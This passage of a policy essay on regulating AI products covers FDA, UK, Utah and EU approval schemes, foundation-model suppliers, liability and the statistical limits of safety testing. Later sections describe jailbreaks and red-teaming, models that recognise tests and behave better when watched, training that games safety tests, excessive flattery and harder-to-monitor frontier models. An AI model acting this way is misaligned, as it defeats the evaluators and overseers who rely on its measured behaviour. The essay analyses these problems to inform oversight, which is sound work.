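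The pilot may also leave doubt about efficacy. The FDA suggests that companies send it performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published guidance does not mention a comparison group. Many people with depression get better without treatment, so an app whose users improve has not necessarily helped them. Refusing to authorise a device also becomes harder once thousands of patients rely on it.

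The UK is planning a more formal version of the same idea. In September 2026, a national commission set up by the MHRA recommended "staged authorisations", which it compared to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. A new product would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well with real patients, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The early stages could take place at hospitals and clinics that have shown they are ready to manage AI, HTN reports. The commission also wants a way to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the FDA does. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but has yet to put them into practice.

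The L-plate scheme would let the regulator veto a product from the start, because even the first stage needs authorisation. In TEMPO, by contrast, the FDA does not intervene at first and decides later.

Utah has let AI act with less supervision than either of these schemes provides for. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a state office can make temporary agreements adjusting how an existing rule applies to one AI product, if the industry's regulator consents. In January 2026 the state allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone, and about 10 percent at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

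In October, Utah also let an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and finally checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

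Reviews of this size can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, reviewers would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100 patients, and about a 61 percent chance among the first 500. If they saw none among 100 patients, they could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, since the short list limits how much damage a mistake can do.

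It is less reassuring for renewals, which cover drugs for chronic illness. At the same error rate, a physician who checked 250 renewals would have a 78 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that renewing a prescription is not a low-risk task. The prescriber may have to notice that the patient's condition has changed, a laboratory test is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had raised its own concerns in a letter in April, including about when it had learned of the agreement. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

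Utah's acne contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), states that it does not endorse or approve the company's AI. It runs for twelve months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. Physicians' checks and the threat of lawsuits thus protect patients, and Utah did not require a controlled trial first.

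### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many applications that fall outside medical regulation. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for selecting job applicants, deciding school admissions and judging whether someone can repay a loan. The Act's duties for these systems take effect later than its bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models.

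Before selling a high-risk system, the maker has to assess and reduce its risks, examine the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee the system. For most uses on the list, the maker then carries out the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements. An outside body examines some biometric systems. EU device law also requires an outside check of most medical devices above the lowest risk class.

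The Act covers a wider range of products than the FDA does, but requires less proof that they work. Hiring software, for example, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its maker must state that level in the instructions. The maker does not have to run a trial comparing the software with the employer's usual method, or agree on an end point with a regulator beforehand. The Act has a counterpart to the change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment do not trigger a new one.

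British experience suggests some caution about self-assessment. The UK commission found that companies had declared many of their own AI products to be class I, the lowest risk class, which left regulators with little understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. It thought some of these products may need more scrutiny before anyone uses them. A firm that classifies its own product has an interest in rating it low risk. Still, self-assessment lets the EU cover thousands of systems that no agency has the staff to examine, and it leaves records that investigators can use if something goes wrong.

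### Cost and delay

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework that is "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The Chamber speaks for device makers and foundation model providers, who would bear much of the cost of stricter review. But delay does harm patients, as the argument over beta-blockers showed. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health care providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments.

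A small calculation shows when a delay is worth it. Take the benefit B, the harm H and the probability p that the product is good from the earlier approval rule, and count B and H over the product's whole life. Selling at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. A perfect trial would keep out every bad product but use up a fraction d of the product's life, so testing first is worth pB(1 − d). Leaving aside what the trial costs, testing first is better when:

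(1 − p)H > dpB

If the benefit of a good product (B) equals the harm of a bad one (H), and the chance that a product is good (p) is 0.9, the trial is worth the wait as long as the delay (d) is less than one ninth of the product's time on sale. That limit is about 13 months for a product sold for ten years, and two months for software replaced after 18 months. If the harm is instead nine times the benefit, almost any delay is justified.

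Short product lives therefore make trials harder to justify for AI than for drugs, even when the trials are feasible. A change control plan helps by letting one approval cover many versions, and staged authorisation lets some patients benefit while the evidence comes in. The best argument for the exchange that the FDA is considering is that monitoring after sale reduces H, but this holds only if the monitoring catches a bad product quickly and someone then withdraws it.

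Some trials are also cheaper than they look. The Swedish researchers could work within a screening programme that women were already attending. A start-up without a partner hospital would find that much harder, so strict rules could favour large companies.

HTN reports that 61 percent of those who answered the UK commission's call for evidence considered the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. The respondents were not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence of what doctors or patients in general think.

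### When the subject did not choose the product

A patient in Utah can sign up for the acne service for $4.99 a month or more. That patient is both the user and the person at risk, and can at least decide whether to take the risk, though without a trial there is no good estimate of its size. A woman whose scan AI software processes has usually made no such decision, because the hospital chose the software.

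At a minimum, a law can require that people be told when AI is used in decisions about them. Patients told the UK commission that they want to know when AI plays a part in their care, and the commission recommended a "proportionate" way of informing them. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems to help make decisions about people must tell them. But people who are told may still be unable to refuse. An applicant who objects to the software may have to give up on the job, and a patient may have no other clinic nearby.

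TEMPO raises a sharper question about consent, because the rules that the FDA might not enforce for a given device include those on informed consent in research and review by an ethics board. These rules protect people on whom researchers test unproven products. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot, and the companies will collect data from the patients who use them. The agency decides device by device which rules to set aside, and patients will have a clinician who can explain the treatment. But if the agency waives the consent rules, some people could take part in what is effectively an experiment without anyone having to tell them so.

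The regulator's choice of end points matters a great deal when the people an application is used on cannot realistically refuse it, because makers design their claims for the organisation that pays. The 44 percent cut in radiologists' work would be a good reason for a hospital to buy the mammography software even if it found no more cancers, but the number of cancers found matters much more to the women being screened. The Swedish trial measured both. An employer may be satisfied with hiring software that saves time and produces acceptable recruits. If those were the only end points, the software could pass review while rejecting good applicants for no reason, and the applicants would have no way of finding out.

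## When an application rests on another company's model

Regulators who review only finished applications rely on the applicant to explain how the product works and to keep it unchanged after approval. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may be unable to do either. The supplier's model can determine when a chatbot refuses to answer, what content it allows, how it formats answers and which version is running, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

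The chatbot's maker can still test the finished product. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA said that device makers must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that tests have to fit the application's particular use. But such tests are hard to interpret without knowing about the underlying model, and they go out of date when that model changes.

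### What a reviewer needs from the supplier

| Information | How it helps to review the symptom-checking chatbot | Why the supplier may withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shows whether the model had already seen the test cases, and whether it learned from patients like the clinic's | Rivals could copy the selection, and copyright owners could sue |
| Known limits | Tells testers where to look, for example at long conversations or less common languages | A frank list puts off customers and may help people who want to misuse the model |
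| Test results | Show how much answers vary and which problems the supplier failed to fix | Bad results are bad advertising |
| Version history | Links each test result to the model that produced it | Promising notice of every change would slow down updates |

If the health company takes its test cases from published case reports, the model's training data may have included the diagnoses, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles new patients.

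At a November 2024 meeting, an FDA advisory committee said it wanted companies to report error rates, stress test results and how often a device makes things up. It noted that this may be difficult when another company owns the model, and thought information about the training data may be important in that case.

A small health company has little power to demand such information. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) warns that suppliers may find it commercially or technically infeasible to give drug companies enough access to their models. Mock and colleagues expect the large suppliers to answer questions about the trustworthiness of their models only under pressure from regulators or the market. This lack of power is the best argument for the AI Now Institute's minimum demand that the law require documentation of foundation models. The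 institute also pointed to an approach from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in which each company in the chain discloses the risks it could not evaluate. Those disclosures could be as useful to the health company as test results.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the health company tested its chatbot on 400 patients who really needed urgent care, and the chatbot recognised 368 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that it catches, was 92 percent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The 95 percent confidence interval is:

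0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.92 ± 0.027

The true sensitivity is therefore probably between 89.3 and 94.7 percent. Then the supplier replaces the model with a new one that does better on general tests.

Some of the evidence still holds. The health company can keep its 400 cases, the doctors' diagnoses and the nurses' results it used for comparison. Any rules it wrote in ordinary code, such as sending everyone who reports chest pain to the emergency department, also work as before.

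The company has to test the model's own behaviour again. It has to measure sensitivity and false alarms, overall and for each group of patients, and check whether the chatbot gives the same advice when someone asks the same question twice. It also has to check that the new model does not refuse to discuss an overdose and that the company's software can still read the model's answers. A new model can be worse on any of these tests even if it is better in general.

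Repeating the test with 400 new emergencies might not be enough. Suppose the new model has lowered the chatbot's sensitivity to 90 percent. The difference between the two test results has a margin of error of about four points, so the company would have about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant fall. The new version would even have a one in ten chance of catching 368 or more of the 400 cases and looking at least as good as the old one.

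To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, the company would need about 3,200 emergencies in each test. If one in 20 patients who contact the clinic has an emergency, each test would need 64,000 patients. If the company enlarged only the second test, even unlimited new cases would let it detect the fall less than a third of the time, because the original 92 percent is also uncertain.

The fall would matter to patients. Out of 10,000 emergencies, the old version would miss about 800 and the new one about 1,000.

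Running both versions on the same 400 cases is more efficient. Suppose the new version misses the same 32 emergencies as the old one and eight others. If the two versions were equally good, all eight disagreements would favor the same version less than 1 percent of the time, so the company has good reason to blame the new model. But if the new version catches 12 of the emergencies the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught, the same net increase of eight misses could easily be chance. For this comparison, the company needs access to the old version or a record of its answers.

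Another possibility is "shadow deployment", in which the new version processes real patients' messages in the background while patients still see the old version's advice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists this among several ways to confirm a device's performance. The method could supply many more cases, if someone later checks which patients had real emergencies.

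All of this depends on the company knowing that the model has changed. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a risk framework from an open-source finance group, warns that a supplier can change a model's behaviour by retraining it or by altering the standing instructions it adds. Customers can guard against this with "version pinning", where the supplier keeps a fixed version available. The health company could also send the model the same questions every day. Unusual changes in the answers would suggest that something had changed, but not show whether patients were worse off. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would control the version, though it might still know little about the training data.

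The FDA has not decided how to treat such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. A change control plan agreed in advance is one possibility, but it would help the health company only if the supplier gave the company enough notice to run the tests.

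### Master files for drugs and for models

Drug companies have long had a similar problem with ingredients. A company may buy an ingredient from a supplier that does not want to reveal how it makes it. The FDA's solution is the drug master file:

1. The supplier sends the FDA confidential details of the ingredient, the factory or the manufacturing process. FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* notes that no law requires it to do so.
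2. It gives its customer a letter of authorisation. The agency cannot look at the file without one, according to Johnson (2026), in *Letters of Authorization*.
3. The customer cites the file in its own application, without having seen the confidential parts.
4. The FDA reviews the information along with that application. It neither approves nor rejects the file itself.
5. If the supplier changes anything in the file, it must notify every authorised customer in writing, under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

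Medical devices have a similar system. FDA's *Device Master Files* tells suppliers to notify customers before changing a product or how it is made. Once the agency has approved a customer's application, the supplier cannot withdraw its authorisation. This rule covers only the paperwork, so a supplier of AI models could presumably still switch off the version that the customer uses.

The August discussion paper asks whether developers of foundation models should be able to submit such files voluntarily. According to HLTH (2026), a file might describe training methods, known limitations, safety measures and tests related to healthcare. Innolitics adds the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. For the chatbot, the commitments about updates may be the most useful part, especially if they state how long a version will remain available and how much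 notice customers will get. The supplier could also let the FDA check whether the health company's test cases were in the training data.

The letter of authorisation would have to name the exact version of the model. In Johnson's hypothetical example, a master file lists two factories, one of which the FDA has never inspected. The drug company uses only the inspected one, but reviewers assume that an applicant uses everything in the file, so the agency turns down the drug. A new letter that names only the inspected factory solves the problem. A file that covered five versions of a model could cause the same confusion.

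Unlike a drug company, which can often analyse an ingredient's purity without knowing the recipe, the health company needs to know the model's weaknesses to design good tests. Only the regulator sees that information in a confidential file, so the supplier should also give its customers a list of known limits, which it can usually write without revealing trade secrets.

It is also unclear how many suppliers would volunteer. One file could save them from answering the same questions for dozens of device makers, but medicine may be a small part of their business. The FDA's plans are at an early stage. The agency's web page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper proposes no change in policy and does not consider whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The United States has no equivalent of the FDA to review such a file for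 software that ranks job applicants.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its capabilities and limits, keep that documentation up to date, and give it directly to companies that build on the model. The documentation must be good enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Its required minimum contents include the type and origin of the training data but not the developer's test results, and the Act lets developers protect trade secrets. Most free and open-source models are exempt from this duty, while developers of the most capable models have additional duties.

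The Act also recognises that someone who modifies a model may create a new one and take on a model developer's duties. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, found it unclear when this would happen, though EU officials expected it to affect very few companies. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that set a rough threshold. A modifier becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

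If the original model took 10²⁶ calculations to train, the health company would have to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ on its own changes. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, uses far less than that. The health company would still be the provider of the chatbot, with whatever duties apply to that product. But computing power measures how much effort a change took, and a change that took little effort can be dangerous.

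### Three ways to regulate modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three options:

- **Regulate downstream developers directly.** They might have to register, test the modified model and report incidents. Regulators could then step in themselves when a modification was dangerous. But there are a great many modifiers. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others.
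- **Make suppliers reduce the risks of modification.** They might have to test what customers could do to a model, leave a safety margin, vet customers or restrict fine-tuning. Regulators would deal with fewer and richer companies, but suppliers cannot foresee every change and might ban useful ones. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models.
- **Add no new duties.** Governments could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how courts should apply the law on negligence. This is the lightest option, but it may give modifiers too little reason to be careful.

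Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules for suppliers. Regulators should then watch for harm and be ready to impose narrow duties downstream. This caution seems sensible, because they found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they suggest this may be partly because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

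The rules for generic drugs suggest one possible duty for downstream developers. A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States has to show that the drug has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. Similarly, a downstream developer could have to show that its modified model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. The comparison is limited because a downstream developer changes the model on purpose, whereas a generic company tries to copy the original drug. Even if the modified model matched the original's safety scores, any new abilities could create new risks.

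Drug companies also need permission for major changes to an approved medicine, though in the EU and UK they can make minor ones by notifying the regulator. Williams and colleagues suggest that if foundation models needed approval before release, major modifications might need re-approval. They also describe the certificates that aviation regulators require for changes to an aircraft. A company that adds new wingtips has to show how they affect the whole aircraft, as well as that the wingtips themselves are sound. The aviation example is closer to the health company's situation, because the health company has to find out how its additions and the supplier's model work together.

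### Fine-tuning, tools and removed safeguards

Williams and colleagues sketch a rule for which modifiers should have duties. The original model must already be regulated, and the modifier must have knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that the risk could now be unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken effective measures to reduce it.

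If the health company fine-tuned the model on medical conversations, it would probably have no duties under this rule or under the EU's threshold. Yet research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The company should therefore repeat the supplier's safety tests, which it can do only if the supplier shares them.

A different problem arises if the company gives the chatbot tools to read patients' records and cancel appointments. This takes no extra training, so the EU's threshold does not apply, but the chatbot can now act on its mistakes. The application's regulator is in the best position to catch this, because it can ask what the product does and how closely a person supervises it.

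Removing a model's safeguards can leave its abilities largely intact. It takes too little computing power to meet the EU's threshold, but the proposed rule would cover it. An addiction clinic may have a legitimate reason to remove them if it needs a chatbot that talks frankly about drug doses, and it could restrict access to its own patients. But someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model to help criminals is unlikely to register, and the supplier cannot take the model back. The proposed rule would work best on identifiable companies, which already have the most to lose from breaking the law.

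### Who should answer for the harm

Sometimes the supplier and the health company both make reasonable choices that are dangerous in combination. Suppose users complain that the supplier's model is alarmist, so the supplier trains a new version to express less concern. In the supplier's tests, the new version gives fewer needless warnings. But the health company has instructed its chatbot to recommend emergency care only when the model expresses strong concern, which worked well with the old version. After the update, the chatbot tells some patients with heart attacks to wait. The supplier could not have found this problem because it did not know about the instruction, and the health company had tested only the old model.

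The health company should be liable to the patient first. It chose the medical purpose, only it can test the whole product, and the patient can find out who it is. The supplier should bear some or all of the cost if it changed the model without notice, gave the health company inaccurate documentation or concealed a weakness it knew about. If the supplier gave proper notice and the health company switched versions without testing, the health company should pay. If both were careful but a test on 400 cases missed a two-point fall, the health company should still compensate the patient and insure itself against such claims, because it earns money from the product and the patient had no way to reduce the risk.

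This could be hard on small companies. Williams and colleagues note that contracts can also shift liability between supplier and customer, so a powerful supplier could require its customers to cover every claim. The law should stop suppliers from using contracts to escape responsibility for missing notices and false documentation. Otherwise, suppliers would have little financial reason to announce their updates.

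An injured patient would also have trouble proving what went wrong, because patients have no access to either company's records. Williams and colleagues mention that lawmakers could create a presumption of responsibility. For example, if a chatbot's error rate rose after an unannounced update, a court could presume that the update caused the harm unless the supplier produced evidence that it didn't.

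The EU has already moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the product. In the heart attack example, the chatbot is fairly clearly defective. The supplier could argue that its model is not defective, because it became dangerous only when combined with an instruction the supplier had never seen.

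## Why testing cannot list a foundation model's harms in advance

The AI Now Institute doubted that testing could identify "the universe of possible harms" of a foundation model in advance. It did not set out its reasoning step by step, but the argument seems to be:

1. To approve a product, a regulator needs a list of harms to test for.
2. The harms a foundation model can cause depend on what people use it for, where they use it and how they have modified it.
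3. Nobody can list all the uses, settings and modifications, because customers keep inventing new ones.
4. Therefore no set of tests covers all the harms.

Whether this limit on testing rules out FDA-style approval depends largely on how complete the list of harms has to be. The FDA approves dozens of drugs a year, although it has never had a complete list of harms for any drug.

### Three ways to miss a harm

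Tests can miss a harm for three different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Why tests miss the harm | Example from medicine | Example from a foundation model | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know about it, but it is rare | A drug destroys the liver of one patient in 20,000 | One conversation in a million encourages someone to attempt suicide | More tests, and monitoring after release |
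| People know about it, but nobody can estimate its probability | Someone deliberately poisons a supply of medicine | A terrorist group uses the model to plan an attack | Measuring what the model is able to do, and limiting the damage |
| Nobody has thought of it | Thalidomide's effect on unborn children, before doctors noticed it | Impossible to say in advance | Gradual release, and people who look for surprises |

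Enough tests could measure the frequency of a harm that is merely rare, but they could not measure the probability of a terrorist attack, because that depends on how many groups would try, how competent they are and what the police do. Attackers will also change their plans if a safeguard gets in their way. Carpenter and Ezell trace this problem to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. A regulator in that position cannot apply the approval rule described earlier, however many conversations it tests.

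Testers cannot list harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell call this "radical uncertainty", a term they borrow from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, and expect AI to bring a lot of it. They also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Testers can also leave out a harm they could easily have imagined, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

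### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester runs n conversations with a model and none of them goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is called the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people have a billion conversations a day with the model, that would be 300,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the tester could not tell which from this test. To bring the upper bound down to 300 failures a day, the tester would need ten million conversations without a failure.

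Drug trials have the same weakness. If none of the 3,000 patients in a large phase 3 trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. The FDA approves such drugs anyway and relies on doctors to report the cases the trial missed. The possibility of rare harms is therefore not by itself a reason to give up on approving foundation models, although a popular model may reach a billion people much faster than any drug.

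The calculation rests on several assumptions, and in practice most of them are too generous to the tester:

- The test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Real users include people who are trying to make the model misbehave, and testers may have too few of them.
- Each conversation is a separate piece of evidence. If the 10,000 conversations are slight variations on 100 scenarios, the upper bound may be closer to 3 in 100.
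- The tester notices every failure. If half go unnoticed, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.
- The model and its users stay the same after the test.

The calculation also counts all failures equally. A regulator might accept 300,000 wrong answers a day about train times, but not 300,000 conversations in which people with chest pain get advice to stay at home.

### A million combinations

An average can hide a problem that affects only some users. Suppose a foundation model has 50 common uses, 20 groups of users who might get different answers, 30 languages and 40 modified versions. (These numbers are invented.) That makes:

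50 × 20 × 30 × 40 = 1.2 million combinations

A version fine-tuned for customer service might give elderly Polish speakers bad advice about their medicines, while every other combination of version, user group and topic works well. To show that the failure rate in each combination is probably below 1 percent, a tester would need 300 conversations without a failure in each, or 360 million in total. Even then, about one in 20 of the combinations with a 1 percent failure rate would pass.

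This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a tester can learn nothing about one combination from the results of another. If use, group, language and version each had a separate effect on the failure rate, and these effects added together, a tester could estimate all of them from fewer than 140 well-chosen combinations. If problems came only from pairs, such as one language with one modification, about 2,500 combinations could include every pair.

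Automated testing makes the numbers even less daunting, because one language model can play the user and another can grade the answers. At one cent per conversation, 360 million conversations would cost $3.6 million, and a large drug trial also costs millions. If the grader wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, people would have to check 360,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take 30,000 hours, or about a year for 15 people. A large AI developer could afford this for a major release, but might have trouble doing it for every update.

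The calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that someone has complete lists of the uses and modifications. A customer may invent a 51st use the day after the test ends. Automated testing can cover many combinations and is very good at finding rare failures of a known kind, but it does little to reveal what is missing from the lists, because the simulated users follow scenarios that somebody thought worth trying. The graders also apply criteria that somebody wrote, so they may well pass an output that is harmful in a new way.

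### Red-teaming

AI developers look for surprises mainly through red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed list of questions, red-teaming lets testers follow up on an odd answer, and they sometimes discover a weakness nobody had predicted. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that red-teaming favours scenarios people have already imagined, like the financial stress tests before 2008 that left out a severe enough fall in house prices. They suggest giving red-teamers more access to the model to study its worst behaviour.

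Developers also use automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and then train the model to resist them. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

This is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and refuses more requests from those it considers risky, which should make it harder to keep trying. More fundamentally, the 91.5 percent comes from OpenAI's own collection of attacks, so it does not measure how the model would respond to other types of attack.

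### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Drug regulators can safely make the equivalent assumption, because a molecule has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home. But an AI model may respond differently when a conversation looks like a test. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and worse elsewhere.

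Models' ability to recognise tests has become a practical concern for evaluators. In March 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect unintended goals, because the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

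Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean conversations are evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises 99 out of 100 tests, the upper bound is 3 in 100. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A tester who doesn't know how often the model recognises tests can't tell which of these figures applies.

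Training can cause a similar problem even if the model never recognises a test. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a model until it scores well on safety tests, the model may learn the behaviour the tests reward without becoming safer in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the alignment tests whose results companies publish. The article also calls the science of measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI "nascent", with no settled methods.

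Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations. They can also study a model's internal workings, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question whether this reveals much about how large models will behave. Or they can watch a model as it works, but in December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

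### Tests that wear out

A test can lose its value over time. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software problems, and was for a while one of the main measures of progress in AI coding. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which made their scores too high, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. A regulator that had written this benchmark into its rules would have had to replace it or keep basing decisions on unreliable scores.

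Tests can also become too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not set an upper bound and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

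Drug tests stay useful for much longer than AI tests. A test for liver damage that worked ten years ago still works, because the human liver has not changed. An AI regulator would have to keep commissioning new tests, and might not know that an old one had become too easy until a model solved it.

### How drug trials find harms that nobody listed

Like a foundation model, a drug has open-ended uses, because doctors may prescribe it for untested purposes. Yet few people would conclude that the FDA should stop approving drugs, which is a good reason to think that approval does not require a complete list of uses.

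Drug trials do not need a complete list of harms either. Researchers record whatever illnesses the patients develop and compare the group that took the drug with the group that did not. If 8 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second get a rash, the researchers will notice it even if nobody expected a rash. They can find an unexpected harm because it usually happens to the people they are already examining. (Thalidomide shows the limits of this, since its worst effects were on patients' children, whom a trial of a sedative would not normally have followed.)

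Something similar could work for a few of foundation models' harms. Researchers could give a random half of a group of volunteers access to a model and check months later whether they had become lonelier or worse at writing. But many of the people a model harms never use it, so this kind of trial would miss the harm to them. For example, a criminal might empty a pensioner's bank account using convincing emails written by a model.

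The comparison with prescribing drugs for unapproved uses also has limits. A drug is the same molecule in a human body whatever a doctor prescribes it for, and the doctor can watch for side effects that researchers have known about for years. In theory infinitely many things could go wrong with a drug, but Carpenter and Ezell consider the number manageable in practice. The uses of a foundation model have less in common. Knowing that a model marks essays fairly does little to help predict what it will do with access to a company's payment system, and people usually use models without a professional's supervision.

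Still, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can study what customers do with it, so it can know more about the model's uses than the argument suggests. If the 50 most common uses made up 99 percent of a billion daily conversations, testers could learn a lot about everyday harms by testing those 50. But the other 1 percent would be ten million conversations a day, and the worst harms may well be among them. The developer of an open-weight model would have no such records when the model runs on other people's computers.

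### Testing for one hazard at a time

A regulator worried about a particular hazard can test whether the model is able to do the dangerous thing, without listing the model's uses. The best example so far is hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, that the institute built to test whether a model can find and exploit a way in by itself. Experts had reviewed the security of the network's design, and nobody had planted a weakness.

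On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to show that the ability exists, even though the sample is far smaller than the millions of conversations above. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78 percent. By the same calculation, a model that failed all 12 times could still have a success rate as high as 22 percent, and a hacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. It is therefore much easier to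 prove that a model has a dangerous ability than to prove that it lacks one.

The results do not measure how much damage the models would do in public use. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. This partly supports the AI Now Institute's criticism of rules that select models for scrutiny by the computing power used to train them. The institute argued that risk depends closely on where people deploy a model. But every customer gets the model's hacking ability, at least if they can get around the safeguards. A regulator could therefore require strong safeguards without knowing who the customers will be or what they want the model for.

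Two tests of the same hazard can give a different impression. FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware, comes from the security company Irregular. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the results were:

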